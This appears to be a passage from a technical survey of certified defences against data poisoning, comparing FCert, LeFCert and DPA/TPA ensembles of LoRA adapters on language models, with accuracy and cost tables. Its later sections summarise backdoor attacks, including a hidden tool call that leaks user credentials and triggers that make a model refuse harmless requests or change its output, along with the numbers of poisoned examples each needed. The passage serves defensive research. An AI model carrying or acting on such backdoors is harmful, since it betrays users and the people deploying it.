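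*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, by Yuni Lai and colleagues, gives certified accuracies for three of these methods on 5-way-10-shot tasks with CLIP features. The attacker's budget is the total number of poisoned examples, as in a Group Attack.

| Dataset | Method | No poison | 1 poisoned | 3 poisoned | 5 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | k-NN | 80% | 76% | 48% | 0% |
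| CIFAR-FS | DPA | 88% | 86% | 60% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% |
| tieredImageNet | k-NN | 82% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
| tieredImageNet | DPA | 88% | 82% | 66% | 0% |
| tieredImageNet | FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% |
| CUB200-2011 | k-NN | 86% | 78% | 46% | 0% |
| CUB200-2011 | DPA | 94% | 92% | 66% | 0% |
| CUB200-2011 | FCert | 96% | 88% | 66% | 0% |

FCert's advantage over DPA is smaller here than the FCert paper suggests. DPA is ahead on two of the three datasets with one poisoned example, and the two methods tie on the bird dataset with three. Each figure comes from only 50 test images, so one image changes it by two points. Most of the gaps amount to one or two images, and only the 12-point gap on CIFAR-FS with three poisoned examples is much larger.

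DPA's figures also depend on the rule that assigns examples to shards. Lai and colleagues describe a hash, but they count one corrupted voter per poisoned example. If the hash covered the content, each replacement could corrupt two voters, so three could corrupt six of the ten, enough to change any prediction. Their numbers therefore fit assignment by slot, the version most favourable to DPA.

### Why voting does worse, and when it should win

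With ten examples per class, FCert can certify a prediction against at most four poisoned examples, and DPA and k-NN against at most four or five. FCert's advantage is that more of its predictions get close to this limit. A DPA voter with one example per class makes noisy predictions, and its vote counts the same whether the prediction was a near tie or clear. FCert sorts all ten distances to a class's examples and discards the extremes, which removes a few unrepresentative examples.

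The gap should be much wider under an Individual Attack. One poisoned example in each of the five classes, each in a different slot, can corrupt five of the ten voters and turn a unanimous vote into a tie. Two per class can corrupt all ten voters. FCert trims each class separately, so in principle it can withstand four poisoned examples per class, or 20 of the 50 examples.

FCert depends on good features, though. Lai and colleagues used GraphCLIP, a backbone for networks and text, to classify research papers by subject in two citation networks. On one of them, CiteSeer, DPA was right 65% of the time without poison and FCert 53%. With one poisoned example DPA still led by 52% to 47%, and FCert overtook it only at three, by 19% to 16%. On the other network, Cora, DPA led without poison by 75% to 71%, but FCert was ahead from the first poisoned example. Discarding eight out of ten distances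 lowers accuracy when the distances are less reliable.

Voting should also do better when a class has several distinct kinds of example and the defender has plenty of data. Suppose 60% of the bank's fraud messages are fake invoices and 40% are phishing attempts. For a new phishing message, the middle distances to the "fraud" class are distances to fake invoices, which may be farther away than the legitimate messages. If so, FCert would misclassify the message however many examples it had. A smaller *K′* would keep some of the phishing distances, but it would also lower the ceiling. With the bank's original 10,000 messages, a linear probe trained on 200 of them would have examples of both kinds of fraud and could learn to recognise each.

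In the few-shot task this advantage disappears, because a voter with one fraud message has an example of only one kind of fraud. The better method therefore depends on both the number of examples and the shape of the classes. If each class forms a single cluster, robust distances keep their advantage even on large datasets. On a five-class task with 1,000 examples per class, FCert's ceiling would be 499 poisoned examples, compared with 12 for an ensemble with 200 examples per voter.

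k-NN lies between these two approaches. It is a vote, but it can recognise a class with several clusters, since only the nearest examples take part. On all of CIFAR-10 with *k* = 5,000, the number of training images in each class, its ceiling is about 2,500 poisoned images. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* reports that CLIP features raised its certified accuracy at 500 poisoned images by 43.0%. In the 5-way-10-shot table above, k-NN is the weakest of the three, probably because ten votes from the neighbourhood include several wrong ones when each class has only ten examples to offer.

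### LeFCert: adding the names of the classes

CLIP can compare an image with text as well as with another image, so the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the class name gives the classifier one more reference point per class. An attacker who poisons the support examples can't change this text reference point. Lai and colleagues use it in LeFCert, a method published in October 2025.

For each class, LeFCert computes two lists of distances: from the test input to each support example, and from each support example to the class name. It trims both lists as FCert does, discarding the *M* largest and *M* smallest. The score of a class, where lower is better, is

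sum of the remaining distances to the test input + λ × (mean of the remaining distances to the class name) × (distance from the test input to the class name).

The number λ sets how much the text counts, and with λ = 0 the method reduces to FCert. To certify a prediction, LeFCert shifts both trimmed lists by the number of poisoned examples, as FCert shifts its one list. It then checks every split of the attacker's budget between the predicted class and a rival. The bounds treat the two lists separately, even though each poisoned example contributes to both, so the certificate is valid but may be looser than necessary. Implementations should sort the distances from smallest to largest, as the proof does, because the opposite order given in the main theorem doesn't match its formulas.

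The weighting also does the opposite of what Lai and colleagues intend. They want the text to count more when the support examples lie close to the class name. Their first formula, which uses similarities, does this, but the final one uses distances, so the weight on the text grows as the examples move away from the name.

On the same 5-way 10-shot tasks, LeFCert's certified accuracy with three poisoned examples was 96% on CIFAR-FS, 92% on tieredImageNet and 84% on CUB200-2011, compared with 72%, 70% and 66% for FCert. Without poison, LeFCert was also more accurate than FCert on the first two datasets, at 98% on both.

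Zero-shot accuracy may account for much of this. The experiments use λ = 25 and, in effect, *M* = 4, which leaves two distances in each list. If the support images lie at a cosine distance of 0.7 from the class name, which is typical of CLIP, the distance from the test image to the name has a weight of 25 × 0.7 = 17.5, while the average distance to the support images has a weight of 2. The support images then have little effect on the decision, so poisoning them changes little. The paper compares LeFCert with k-NN, DPA and FCert, but not with CLIP's zero-shot classifier.

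With five poisoned examples, LeFCert's certified accuracy is zero on all three datasets. The attacker now controls one of the two remaining distances to the class name. Raising it from 0.7 to 2, the largest possible cosine distance, nearly doubles the weight on the text and sharply increases the predicted class's score. LeFCert would have kept its guarantee here if it had ignored the support examples.

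Lai and colleagues also propose two variants. LeFCert-C covers an attacker who must use one poisoned support set against all test inputs. It checks every way to divide the budget among the classes (126 for four poisoned examples and five classes) and counts how many predictions each division could change. The table gives certified accuracy in one random draw of five classes, with 100 test images per class.

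| Dataset | Method | No poison | 2 poisoned | 4 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | 85% | 72% | 37% |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert-C | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| tieredImageNet | FCert | 88% | 76% | 49% |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert | 99% | 93% | 71% |
| tieredImageNet | LeFCert-C | 99% | 95% | 85% |

For the same classifier and attacker, the collective count adds 14 points on tieredImageNet with four poisoned examples. Chen and colleagues use an integer program to compute their collective certificate for bagging.

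The other variant, LeFCert-L, assumes that the attacker can change each poisoned image only slightly. It averages the features of 1,000 noisy copies of every image, which limits how far a small change to the image can move the average. A version that also removes the noise with an image-generating model certified 48% of tieredImageNet images with seven poisoned examples, where the basic method certifies none. On CIFAR-FS, its accuracy without poison fell to 68%. The attacker could change each image by at most 0.1 in Euclidean distance across all pixels, which is very small, and a scammer who writes his own messages has no such limit.

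FCert and LeFCert both take for granted that nobody has tampered with the pretrained backbone.

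## LoRA adapters as voters on language models

Linear probes and robust distances give each message a label from a fixed list. Suppose the bank also wants its model to write replies and call tools, such as one that holds a payment and one that releases it. A LoRA adapter allows this because it adjusts the language model itself, which still writes text.

The bank would train one adapter per shard:

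1. Hash each of the 10,000 training examples to one of 50 shards.
2. For each shard, start from the same frozen model and train a new adapter on that shard's 200 or so examples.
3. For a new message, run the model once with each adapter. Each of the 50 adapted models votes for the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word.
4. Add the winning token to the reply, give the longer text to all 50 models and vote again.

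Unlike ridge regression, adapter training has no formula that gives the result directly, so the bank has to sort each shard and fix the random seed, as Levine and Feizi did. Graphics processors can still add the same numbers in a different order from run to run, and training can magnify the resulting rounding differences, so the engineers also need their software's deterministic mode. Adapters change the model's internal calculations, so the voters can't share one set of stored features, which makes the ensemble slow to run.

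### Why text needs more than a label certificate

Mihnea Ghitu and Matthew Wicker extended DPA to generated text in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (February 2026). DPA certifies one prediction at a time, but each token in a reply depends on the tokens before it. If an attacker changes the first token, the voters predict the second from different text, and the second token's certificate no longer applies.

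A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ replies of 100 tokens, so the voters' replies will often differ in wording even when they have the same meaning.

Most changes of wording do no harm. Ghitu and Wicker compare two answers about cleaning a surface. One starts with "You" and recommends bleach and water. The other starts with "To" and recommends bleach and ammonia, which together give off toxic gas. DPA would count the different opening word as a successful attack, although only the chemicals matter. But in a laboratory instruction, changing 2.3 grams to 2.2 could matter a great deal.

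They therefore define two guarantees against an attacker who makes up to *k* insertions or deletions in the training data:

- **Stability:** the attacker cannot change any token.
- **Validity:** the attacker cannot make the ensemble produce a chosen harmful output.

DPA's formula already certifies the stability of a single token. Validity usually holds against more poisoned data, because the attacker has to produce one particular output, not just change the original one.

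### Targeted Partition Aggregation on 20 votes

Ghitu and Wicker certify validity with Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA). Suppose 20 adapters vote on the first word of the bank assistant's next action. Nine choose "hold", eight choose "flag", three choose "ask" and none chooses "release". Ties go to the word that comes first in that list. The scammer wants "release".

Each poisoned example lets the attacker switch one voter to "release". His best move is always to take a vote from the leading word, because taking one from any other word leaves the leader's total unchanged.

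| Poisoned examples | Hold | Flag | Ask | Release | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 0 | hold |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 | hold, by the tie rule |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 2 | flag |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | hold, by the tie rule |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 | flag |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | hold, by the tie rule |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 | flag, by the tie rule |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 | release |

The prediction is therefore valid against six poisoned examples. Its stability radius is zero, since one example that switches a voter from "hold" to "flag" changes the winner. Comparing "release" with "hold" alone would certify validity against only four poisoned examples, because it ignores that "release" must also overtake "flag".

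The table has a short general form. Let *v* be the target's votes before the attack and *n_c* the votes of each other word. After *x* poisoned examples the target has at most *v* + *x* votes, so every rival must be down to *v* + *x* − 1 if the target loses ties. The attack can succeed only if

Σ*_c* max(0, *n_c* − (*v* + *x* − 1)) ≤ *x*.

The left side counts the votes the attacker has to remove from rivals. With *x* = 6 it is 4 + 3 = 7, which is too many, and with *x* = 7 it is 3 + 2 = 5, which is few enough. If all 20 voters had chosen "hold", the attack would take 11 examples, so the largest possible radius is still half the number of voters.

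Ghitu and Wicker use a formula that lowers the leading words' vote counts together, one level at a time, and gives those votes to the target. As printed, it returns the target's final vote count, which equals the number of poisoned examples only if the target started with no votes. A defender therefore has to subtract any votes it started with. Ghitu and Wicker define the radius as the size of the smallest successful attack, which is one more than the number of poisoned examples the prediction withstands.

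### Sentences, phrases and conversations

The ensemble certifies the stability of a whole reply by computing a radius for each token as it writes and taking the smallest. Suppose the reply is "Your payment is on hold", each word is one token, and the radii are 8, 6, 9, 7 and 3. With five poisoned examples, the attacker can't change the first word, so the voters receive the same text when they vote on the second, and so on up to "on". The attacker may be able to change "hold", so the whole reply has a radius of 3. A word with a small radius also limits the guarantee for every word after it, because changing that word changes the text the voters receive next.

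Validity applies to a harmful sentence that the defender specifies in advance. For each word, the defender gives the voters the preceding words and uses TPA to find how many poisoned examples would make them add that word. Suppose the sentence is "release the payment now" and forcing its four words takes 7, 2, 2 and 3 examples. The later words are easy to force because the model is already partway through the sentence. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest number, 2. This is safe but pessimistic, because the attacker has to force all four words with a single poisoned dataset, which takes at least 7 examples.

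This guarantee covers only the wording on the defender's list. An unlisted phrase such as "let the transfer through" would serve a scammer equally well. Validity suits tool calls better than free text because the bank can list every tool its assistant can call.

Voting on each token also makes the voters wait for one another. In the phrase version, each voter instead generates several tokens independently, and the ensemble votes on the whole phrase as if it were a label. DPA and TPA then apply unchanged, but the votes may split among different wordings of the same answer. If nine voters write "your payment is on hold", six write "we have paused your payment" and five write "your payment is paused", an attacker can make the ensemble output a phrase of his choice with six poisoned examples. If the 20 voters wrote 20 different phrases, two poisoned voters that wrote the same phrase would win.

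The multi-turn version assumes that a customer who gets a strange reply asks "Are you sure?", and that the attack must succeed in every turn with the same poisoned dataset. Poisoning a shard gains the attacker nothing in a turn where its voter already sided with him, so the shards that help most in one turn may help little in another. Ghitu and Wicker find the worst case with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers. It finds the set of shards within the attacker's budget whose poisoning overturns the largest share of replies. Their theorem describes the result as the share of replies that survive, but it is the share overturned, so the surviving share is one minus the result.

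### Calling tools with 500 adapters

Ghitu and Wicker tested TPA on Toucan, a dataset in which models call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface to outside software. They kept the 150 most common tools, which left 50,000 examples, and split these into 500 shards of 100. On each shard they trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter for OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model. They tried adapters on all 16 layers and on only the last three, which run faster.

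| Voters | Picks the right tool | Median radius | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters on all layers | 67% | 249 | 0.5% |
| Adapters on the last three layers | 54% | 163 | 0.33% |
| No fine-tuning | 40% | fine-tuning data has no effect | |

In the evaluation, every tool other than the ensemble's choice counted as unsafe. Validity then means that the chosen tool stays the same, so the test is much like ordinary classification with 150 classes. A bank that treated only the release tool as unsafe could sometimes certify more.

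A radius of 249 is about the maximum for 500 voters, so nearly all of the adapters chose the same tool on at least half of the test prompts. This is surprising because a shard of 100 examples can't cover all 150 tools. If the tools were equally common, a shard would lack any given tool with probability (1 − 1/150)¹⁰⁰, or 51%, and would contain about 73 of the 150 on average.

Two things could explain the agreement. Prompts for tool use normally list the available tools with descriptions, so an adapter may learn to choose from a list without seeing every tool in training. Or a few tools may account for most of the prompts, so nearly every shard would have examples of them. Accuracy broken down by tool would help separate these explanations, but Ghitu and Wicker report only overall accuracy.

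The radii also depend on whether their code subtracts the target's starting votes, which the printed formula leaves out. Without the subtraction, a 300 to 200 split between two tools would get a radius of about 167, although about 50 poisoned examples could overturn it. The median of 249 would hardly change, because when every other tool is a possible target, only a nearly unanimous vote gives a radius that high, but the median of 163 could be too high.

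The experiment has no single adapter trained on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost to sharding is unknown. The ensemble's 27-point gain over the bare model shows that the adapters learned something from their shards. A single adapter trained on 500 times as much data as each of them might score 70% or 90%, and the case for the ensemble would be much weaker at 90%.

Certified accuracy is missing too. If 67% of the answers are right and at least half have a radius of 249 or more, then between 17% and 67% of the answers are both right and certified at that radius. The bare model gets 40% right whatever the attacker does to the fine-tuning data, so against an attacker with 249 examples, the ensemble's guaranteed accuracy could be higher or lower than the accuracy without fine-tuning. For the adapters on the last three layers, the certified accuracy at a radius of 163 lies between 4% and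 54%.

The certificate also depends on how the examples were assigned to shards. A content hash would produce shards of uneven size, mostly between 80 and 120 examples, whereas Ghitu and Wicker describe 500 shards of 100. If they assigned examples by position, the certificate covers about 249 replaced examples but no added or deleted ones.

### Preference tuning with 20 adapters

Companies also fine-tune models on people's preferences between pairs of replies. Ghitu and Wicker used HH-RLHF, a collection of such pairs from Anthropic in which people judged replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. They split it into 20 shards and trained a rank-64 adapter on each with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. They did this for OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B.

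The first measure is the share of test prompts for which poisoning provably can't change the reply's first token. The first token matters because many attacks on a model's safety training work by changing its opening word from "Sorry" to "Sure". With 20 voters, DPA can certify a prediction against at most nine poisoned examples, and it reaches nine only when the vote is unanimous.

| Model | Vote | 1 poisoned | 3 poisoned | 5 poisoned | 7 poisoned | 9 poisoned |
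|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | DPA | 94.6% | 83.2% | 70.2% | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMo-1B | DPA with run-off | 100.0% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 85.5% | 62.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | DPA | 86.3% | 66.2% | 45.2% | 26.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | DPA with run-off | 100.0% | 98.9% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 42.4% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | DPA | 91.8% | 79.7% | 67.4% | 50.2% | 22.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | DPA with run-off | 100.0% | 99.2% | 94.8% | 80.1% | 53.9% |

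Run-Off Election, which holds a second vote between the two leading choices, helps far more here than on images, where it added two to five points. With five poisoned examples, it doubles Gemma's figure. A reply can open with many interchangeable words, so more votes go to tokens outside the top two, and the run-off lets those voters choose between the two leaders.

Some of the gain may also come from the run-off removing sampling noise. The voters picked tokens at a temperature of 0.25, which leaves some randomness in the choice, so a voter sometimes votes for a token it scored second. The run-off compares scores directly. The proof holds only if the sampling uses fixed seeds, because otherwise a voter could change its vote without any poison.

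The 100% figures are also hard to explain. A run-off can't help when the vote splits almost evenly between two tokens, so reaching 100% requires that no test prompt produced such a split.

The second measure is the stability horizon, the average number of tokens from the start of the reply that provably can't change.

| Model | Vote | 1 poisoned | 3 poisoned | 5 poisoned | 7 poisoned | 9 poisoned |
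|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | DPA | 6.14 | 2.82 | 1.44 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-1B | DPA with run-off | 8.09 | 6.55 | 3.65 | 1.89 | 0.80 |
| Gemma2-2B | DPA | 5.75 | 2.55 | 1.26 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Gemma2-2B | DPA with run-off | 8.31 | 5.92 | 3.18 | 1.74 | 0.78 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | DPA | 6.30 | 3.46 | 2.08 | 1.22 | 0.45 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | DPA with run-off | 7.96 | 7.67 | 4.52 | 2.68 | 1.30 |

Even with a run-off and a single poisoned example, the guarantee covers only about eight tokens, fewer than most sentences contain. With five poisoned examples, it covers three to five tokens.

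Validity holds for more tokens. For each prompt, Ghitu and Wicker tried to prevent the HH-RLHF reply that was helpful but possibly unsafe. With five poisoned examples, TPA certified that the attacker couldn't force the first token of that reply on 96% to 99% of prompts. The average validity horizon, the number of tokens before the attacker could force the unsafe reply, was 18 to 22. With nine poisoned examples, the share of prompts certified at the first token fell to between 26% and 55%, and the horizon fell to 8 or 9 tokens. Each certificate rules out only one particular reply, so the attacker might still be able to force a different unsafe one.

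With nine poisoned examples, the collective method raised the first-token figures to between 93% and 99%. Ghitu and Wicker computed these over batches of 100 separate prompts, so they bound how many prompts in a batch a single poisoned dataset can affect. For an attacker targeting only one prompt, the earlier, lower figures apply.

They also repeated the test with five-token phrases, using OLMo and Gemma. The guarantees were similar for the first ten tokens, and later phrases were more robust. They attribute this to the voters' tendency to fall back on stock refusals, which is stronger when each shard has little data. The certificate therefore grew partly because the voters had learned less from their data.

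Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, is much more secure than DPO. Their experiments can't show this because the tool-calling test had 500 voters and a short list of tools, while the DPO test had 20 voters and free text. With 20 voters, the radius can't exceed nine even with perfect agreement.

### An attack on a tenth of the data

Ghitu and Wicker also attacked the preference-tuned models. They altered about 10% of the training pairs so that the preferred reply mentioned a chosen subject (immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla) when the prompt ended with "What do you think?". They measured success by how much more often the model mentioned the subject than a model trained on clean data did.

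Across three models, four subjects and two temperatures, the increase ranged from 1.3 to 48.9 percentage points for a single model and from 0 to 5.7 for the ensemble of 20. The ensemble had the smaller increase in all 24 comparisons. The ensemble reduced the increase most on OLMo with Trump as the subject, from 47.0 to 1.9 points. Gemma was fairly resistant without an ensemble, with increases of at most 13.3 points.

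This attack poisoned a tenth of HH-RLHF, which is many thousands of pairs, and the certificate covers at most nine. Every shard must have contained poisoned pairs, so the proof doesn't apply to the result. The attack also wasn't designed to beat a voting ensemble.

The cause of the improvement is uncertain too. To keep total training equal, Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each voter for 250. Each voter saw about a twentieth of the poisoned pairs and had a twentieth of the steps to learn from them. Wang and Feizi found on ImageNet that an attack can weaken when the training set shrinks, even if the share of poison stays the same. A single adapter trained on one shard would show how much of the gain came from voting, but the experiment doesn't include one.

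### How much poison a single fine-tuned model withstands

A radius of 249 or 9 is easier to judge next to the number of poisoned examples that attackers need when there is no ensemble, which several recent studies measured for backdoors. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) searched for the small sets of poisoned examples that do the most damage, for instance by making a model refuse harmless requests. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) attacked an adapter that flags prompt injections, inputs written to hijack a model. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German when the input contained a trigger. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to add a hidden tool call that leaked the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026.

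| Model and backdoor | Other training examples | Poisoned examples | Triggered inputs on which it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, three backdoors, selected examples | 900 to 1,000 | 5 to 9 | 58% to 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompt-injection filter | 546 | 15 | nearly all |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, prompt-injection filter | 546 | 25 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, switch to German | about 1,000 to 100,000 | 50 to 90 | over 80% |
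| Qwen3-4B, hidden tool call | 795 to 3,181 | at least 750, usually about 1,000 | at least 90% |

The nine poisoned examples certified for preference tuning match only the count in the first row. The 249 certified for tool calling exceed every count except the last, which comes from the attack most like the tool-calling task. Across 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues never got the hidden tool call to work reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. If that holds for other tool-calling backdoors, an attacker with 249 examples would fail even without the ensemble, and an attacker with 1,000 would have far more than the certificate covers.

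The ensemble might still stop the larger attack, because 1,000 poisoned examples spread over 500 shards leave only about two in each. Muhamed and colleagues ran smaller tests at almost exactly this scale. With 100 clean examples, two selected poisoned ones made Llama-3-8B agree to harmful requests on 74% of the test prompts that contained the trigger. Two poisoned examples chosen at random averaged 28%. Training went over the data 50 times, which makes a few examples easier to memorise. The results suggest that DPA is pessimistic in assuming that one poisoned example is enough to corrupt a voter, but perhaps only by a factor of two when the attacker is skilled.

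The counts also depend on the training settings, so none of them is a safe limit:

- **Choice of examples.** Random sets of the same size worked on 20% to 34% of triggered inputs in the full-size Llama tests, compared with 58% to 80% for selected sets.
- **Learning rate.** With 1,000 training examples, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned examples at their highest setting and 90 at their lowest to exceed 80% success.
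- **Adapter rank.** With 25 poisoned examples, Lelle found that a backdoor worked 53% of the time on a rank-8 adapter and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32. Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling adapters had rank 8.
- **Random seed.** Four of Pallakonda and colleagues' runs with identical data counts but different seeds succeeded between 23% and 99.7% of the time.

Studies disagree on whether more clean data helps. Souly and colleagues and Pallakonda and colleagues found that attack success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data and kept the same poisoned sets. The attacks then stopped working when each training step used the whole dataset, but with the usual small batches, some runs still reached 71% attack success.

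An adapter may also be harder to backdoor than a fully fine-tuned model. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that the low rank gives the attacker less room to plant a special response to a trigger, but makes the model more vulnerable to poison that only lowers its accuracy. Their theory assumes an infinitely wide network in which adapter and full training differ in only one layer, though their experiments on language models agreed with it. For the bank, adapters would then be better voters against the scammer's trigger phrase than against a careless contractor who mislabels messages at random.

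A vote count doesn't measure any of this resistance. Measuring it would take a separate count for each adapter, like the counts in EnsembleCert, but those cover only flipped labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* ends by calling for such certificates for networks of finite width. No one appears to have published them for LoRA adapters, and Ghitu and Wicker's experiments seem to be the only ones that certify a vote over adapters on a language model.

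## What the ensemble costs to train and to run

Sharding divides the training data among the voters, so training them all takes about as much computation as training one model on all the data. Every voter has to process each new input, though, which multiplies the computation per answer unless the voters can share most of it. On a single graphics processor, Ghitu and Wicker trained and deployed 500 adapters in under two hours, but the adapters took 150 seconds to choose one tool, compared with 0.3 seconds for the model without adapters.

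Most of the computation happens in the backbone. *F* is the number of multiply-adds (one multiplication followed by one addition) in a forward pass, which runs one input through the backbone.

### Training

With linear probes, the backbone runs once on each training example, so the bank needs 10,000*F* of backbone compute regardless of the number of shards. The stored features take 40 megabytes at four bytes per number.

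Fitting the heads then costs very little. When a shard has fewer examples than features, ridge regression has an equivalent formula with a smaller matrix to invert:

*W* = *X*ᵀ(*XX*ᵀ + λ*I*)⁻¹*Y*.

A shard of 200 messages gives a 200 by 200 matrix, and fitting a head to it takes about 43 million multiply-adds, or about 2.1 billion for all 50 heads. Fitting a single head to all 10,000 messages would take about 10 billion, so sharding reduces the computation in this step.

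Software overhead can cancel the time saved by training only linear heads. Levine and Feizi's linear heads on CIFAR-10 took 0.94 minutes each with 50 shards and 0.33 minutes each with 1,000, although the shards were 20 times smaller. The total rose from 47 minutes to 330, slightly more than the 300 minutes for 1,000 small networks trained from scratch. They report a constant overhead for each classifier. A program that loads the stored features once and solves for all the heads in turn should avoid most of it.

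Training adapters requires running the backbone at every step, but the total compute need not grow with the number of shards, because it depends on how many examples the models process, counting repeats. If each of *k* voters takes 1/*k* of the steps that a single model would take, at the same batch size, the total is the same. Ghitu and Wicker's preference tuning worked this way. For OLMo, with 80 preference pairs per step, training 20 adapters for 250 steps each processes 400,000 pairs, the same as training one model for 5,000 steps.

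Equal total step counts don't make the training equivalent. Ghitu and Wicker list a warm-up of 100 steps, during which the learning rate climbs to its full value. If the voters followed the same schedule, they spent 40% of their training warming up, compared with 2% for the single model. If voters needed more steps to learn their shards well, the total would rise, and it would be *k* times as high in the worst case, where each voter needs as many steps as the single model.

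The tool-calling adapters had only 100 examples each, and training 500 of them in two hours leaves about 14 seconds for each. Training several at once can help keep the processor busy. *ALTO* (2026) describes a system that combines the batches of several training jobs, runs them through the frozen backbone together and applies each adapter's small matrices separately. The number of examples stays the same. This matters for a certificate because processing a shard alongside others can change how its numbers round, so the bank should check that each adapter is identical to one trained alone.

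### Answering with probes

All the probes share one backbone pass per input. With *d* features and *C* classes, a prediction costs

*F* + *kdC*.

For 1,000 probes, 768 features and 10 classes, the second term is 7.68 million multiply-adds. ViT-B/16, a common image backbone with 768 features, takes 16.9 billion multiply-adds for one image of 224 by 224 pixels, according to Hugging Face's *Model card for vit_base_patch16_224.augreg2_in21k_ft_in1k*. The thousand probes add 0.045% to that. A defender would need about 2.2 million probes before voting took as much computation as extracting the features.

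The probes also take little storage. Together they have 7.69 million parameters, including bias terms, which is about 9% of the backbone's 86.6 million.

### Answering with adapters

Voters with adapters in every layer share no computation, so a prediction takes about *kF* of compute, plus a little for the adapters. Ghitu and Wicker ran their voters one after another, and 500 runs of 0.3 seconds add up to the 150 seconds they measured.

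The voters can share the early layers if the defender adapts only the last ones. When the adapted layers make up a fraction *p* of the backbone, a prediction costs

*F*((1 − *p*) + *kp*).

With 3 of 16 layers adapted and 500 shards, this is 94.6*F* instead of 500*F*, a 5.3-fold reduction. Ghitu and Wicker measured a reduction of up to 5.9-fold. By this count the reduction cannot exceed 1/*p*, or 5.33, so something besides the shared layers must have contributed, perhaps shorter answers or noise in the timing. The faster ensemble still took about 25 seconds per call.

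Adapting fewer layers reduces compute only up to a point. With 500 voters, adapting even one layer out of 16 would take about 32*F* of compute, because all 500 have to run that layer.

Ghitu and Wicker note that running the voters in parallel would bring the latency back to 0.3 seconds. That takes many more processors but the same amount of computation. If the bank's assistant made 1,000 tool calls a day, the bare model would need five minutes of processor time. The 500 adapters would need about 42 hours, which would occupy nearly two processors around the clock.

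### Narrower networks trained from scratch

Wang and Feizi tried to remove the *k*-fold increase in computation in a different way, by shrinking the voters. A network's computation grows roughly with the square of its width, the number of channels in each layer. Their square-root scaling divides the width by √*k*, so each voter needs about 1/*k* of the computation. All *k* voters together should then need as much computation per prediction as one full-width network. Training them all should take 1/*k* of the computation needed to train that network, since each voter also sees only 1/*k* of the data.

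These timings are for 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet photographs on one graphics processor. The last two columns give the time to classify 50,000 images in batches of 512 or 128.

| Shards | Training, all voters | Classifying, batches of 512 | Classifying, batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
| 4 | 3.3 hours | 29.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds |
| 9 | 2.9 hours | 56.0 seconds | 58.9 seconds |
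| 16 | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds | 119.4 seconds |

The sixteen-shard ensemble trained in little more than half the time of one model, though the ideal training time was 20 minutes. It took almost six times as long as one model to classify images in large batches and eight times as long in smaller batches.

Some of the gap comes from layers whose computation falls only in proportion to their width. The output layer has one weight for each feature and class, so 16 output layers, each a quarter as wide, need four times as much computation as one full-width layer. That layer is large with 1,000 classes, but would hardly matter with the bank's three. Overhead probably explains much of the rest, because larger batches cut the time for 16 voters by 35% but for the single model by only 8%.

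At best, square-root scaling would reduce the ensemble's compute to that of one full-width network, and an ensemble of probes is already within a fraction of a percent of that.

### Serving many adapters in one batch

Companies that host customized language models have a related problem, because each customer's requests need a different adapter. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes the usual solution. The server batches the requests, multiplies all their inputs by the frozen weights together, then computes each request's own adapter update and adds it to the result. The bank could copy a message 50 times, attach a different adapter to each copy and run the copies as one batch.

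*LoRazor* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) measures the overhead of serving multiple adapters in vLLM, a widely used serving program, on an H100 GPU. The batch stays at 256 requests while the number of adapters varies.

| Model | Time per step with 8 adapters | Time per step with 128 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.9 ms | 48.8 ms |
| Mistral-7B | 35.7 ms | 80.0 ms |

Each step writes one token for every request. Using sixteen times as many adapters made a step a little over twice as slow, which is still far faster than running the adapters in turn. With 128 voters, a batch of 256 would hold two messages. An ensemble of 500 would need about four such batches per token, or roughly 0.2 seconds on the Llama model, so a tool call of 20 tokens would take about four seconds plus the time to read the prompt. The comparison with Ghitu and Wicker's 150 seconds is rough because they used a smaller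 model and a slower processor.

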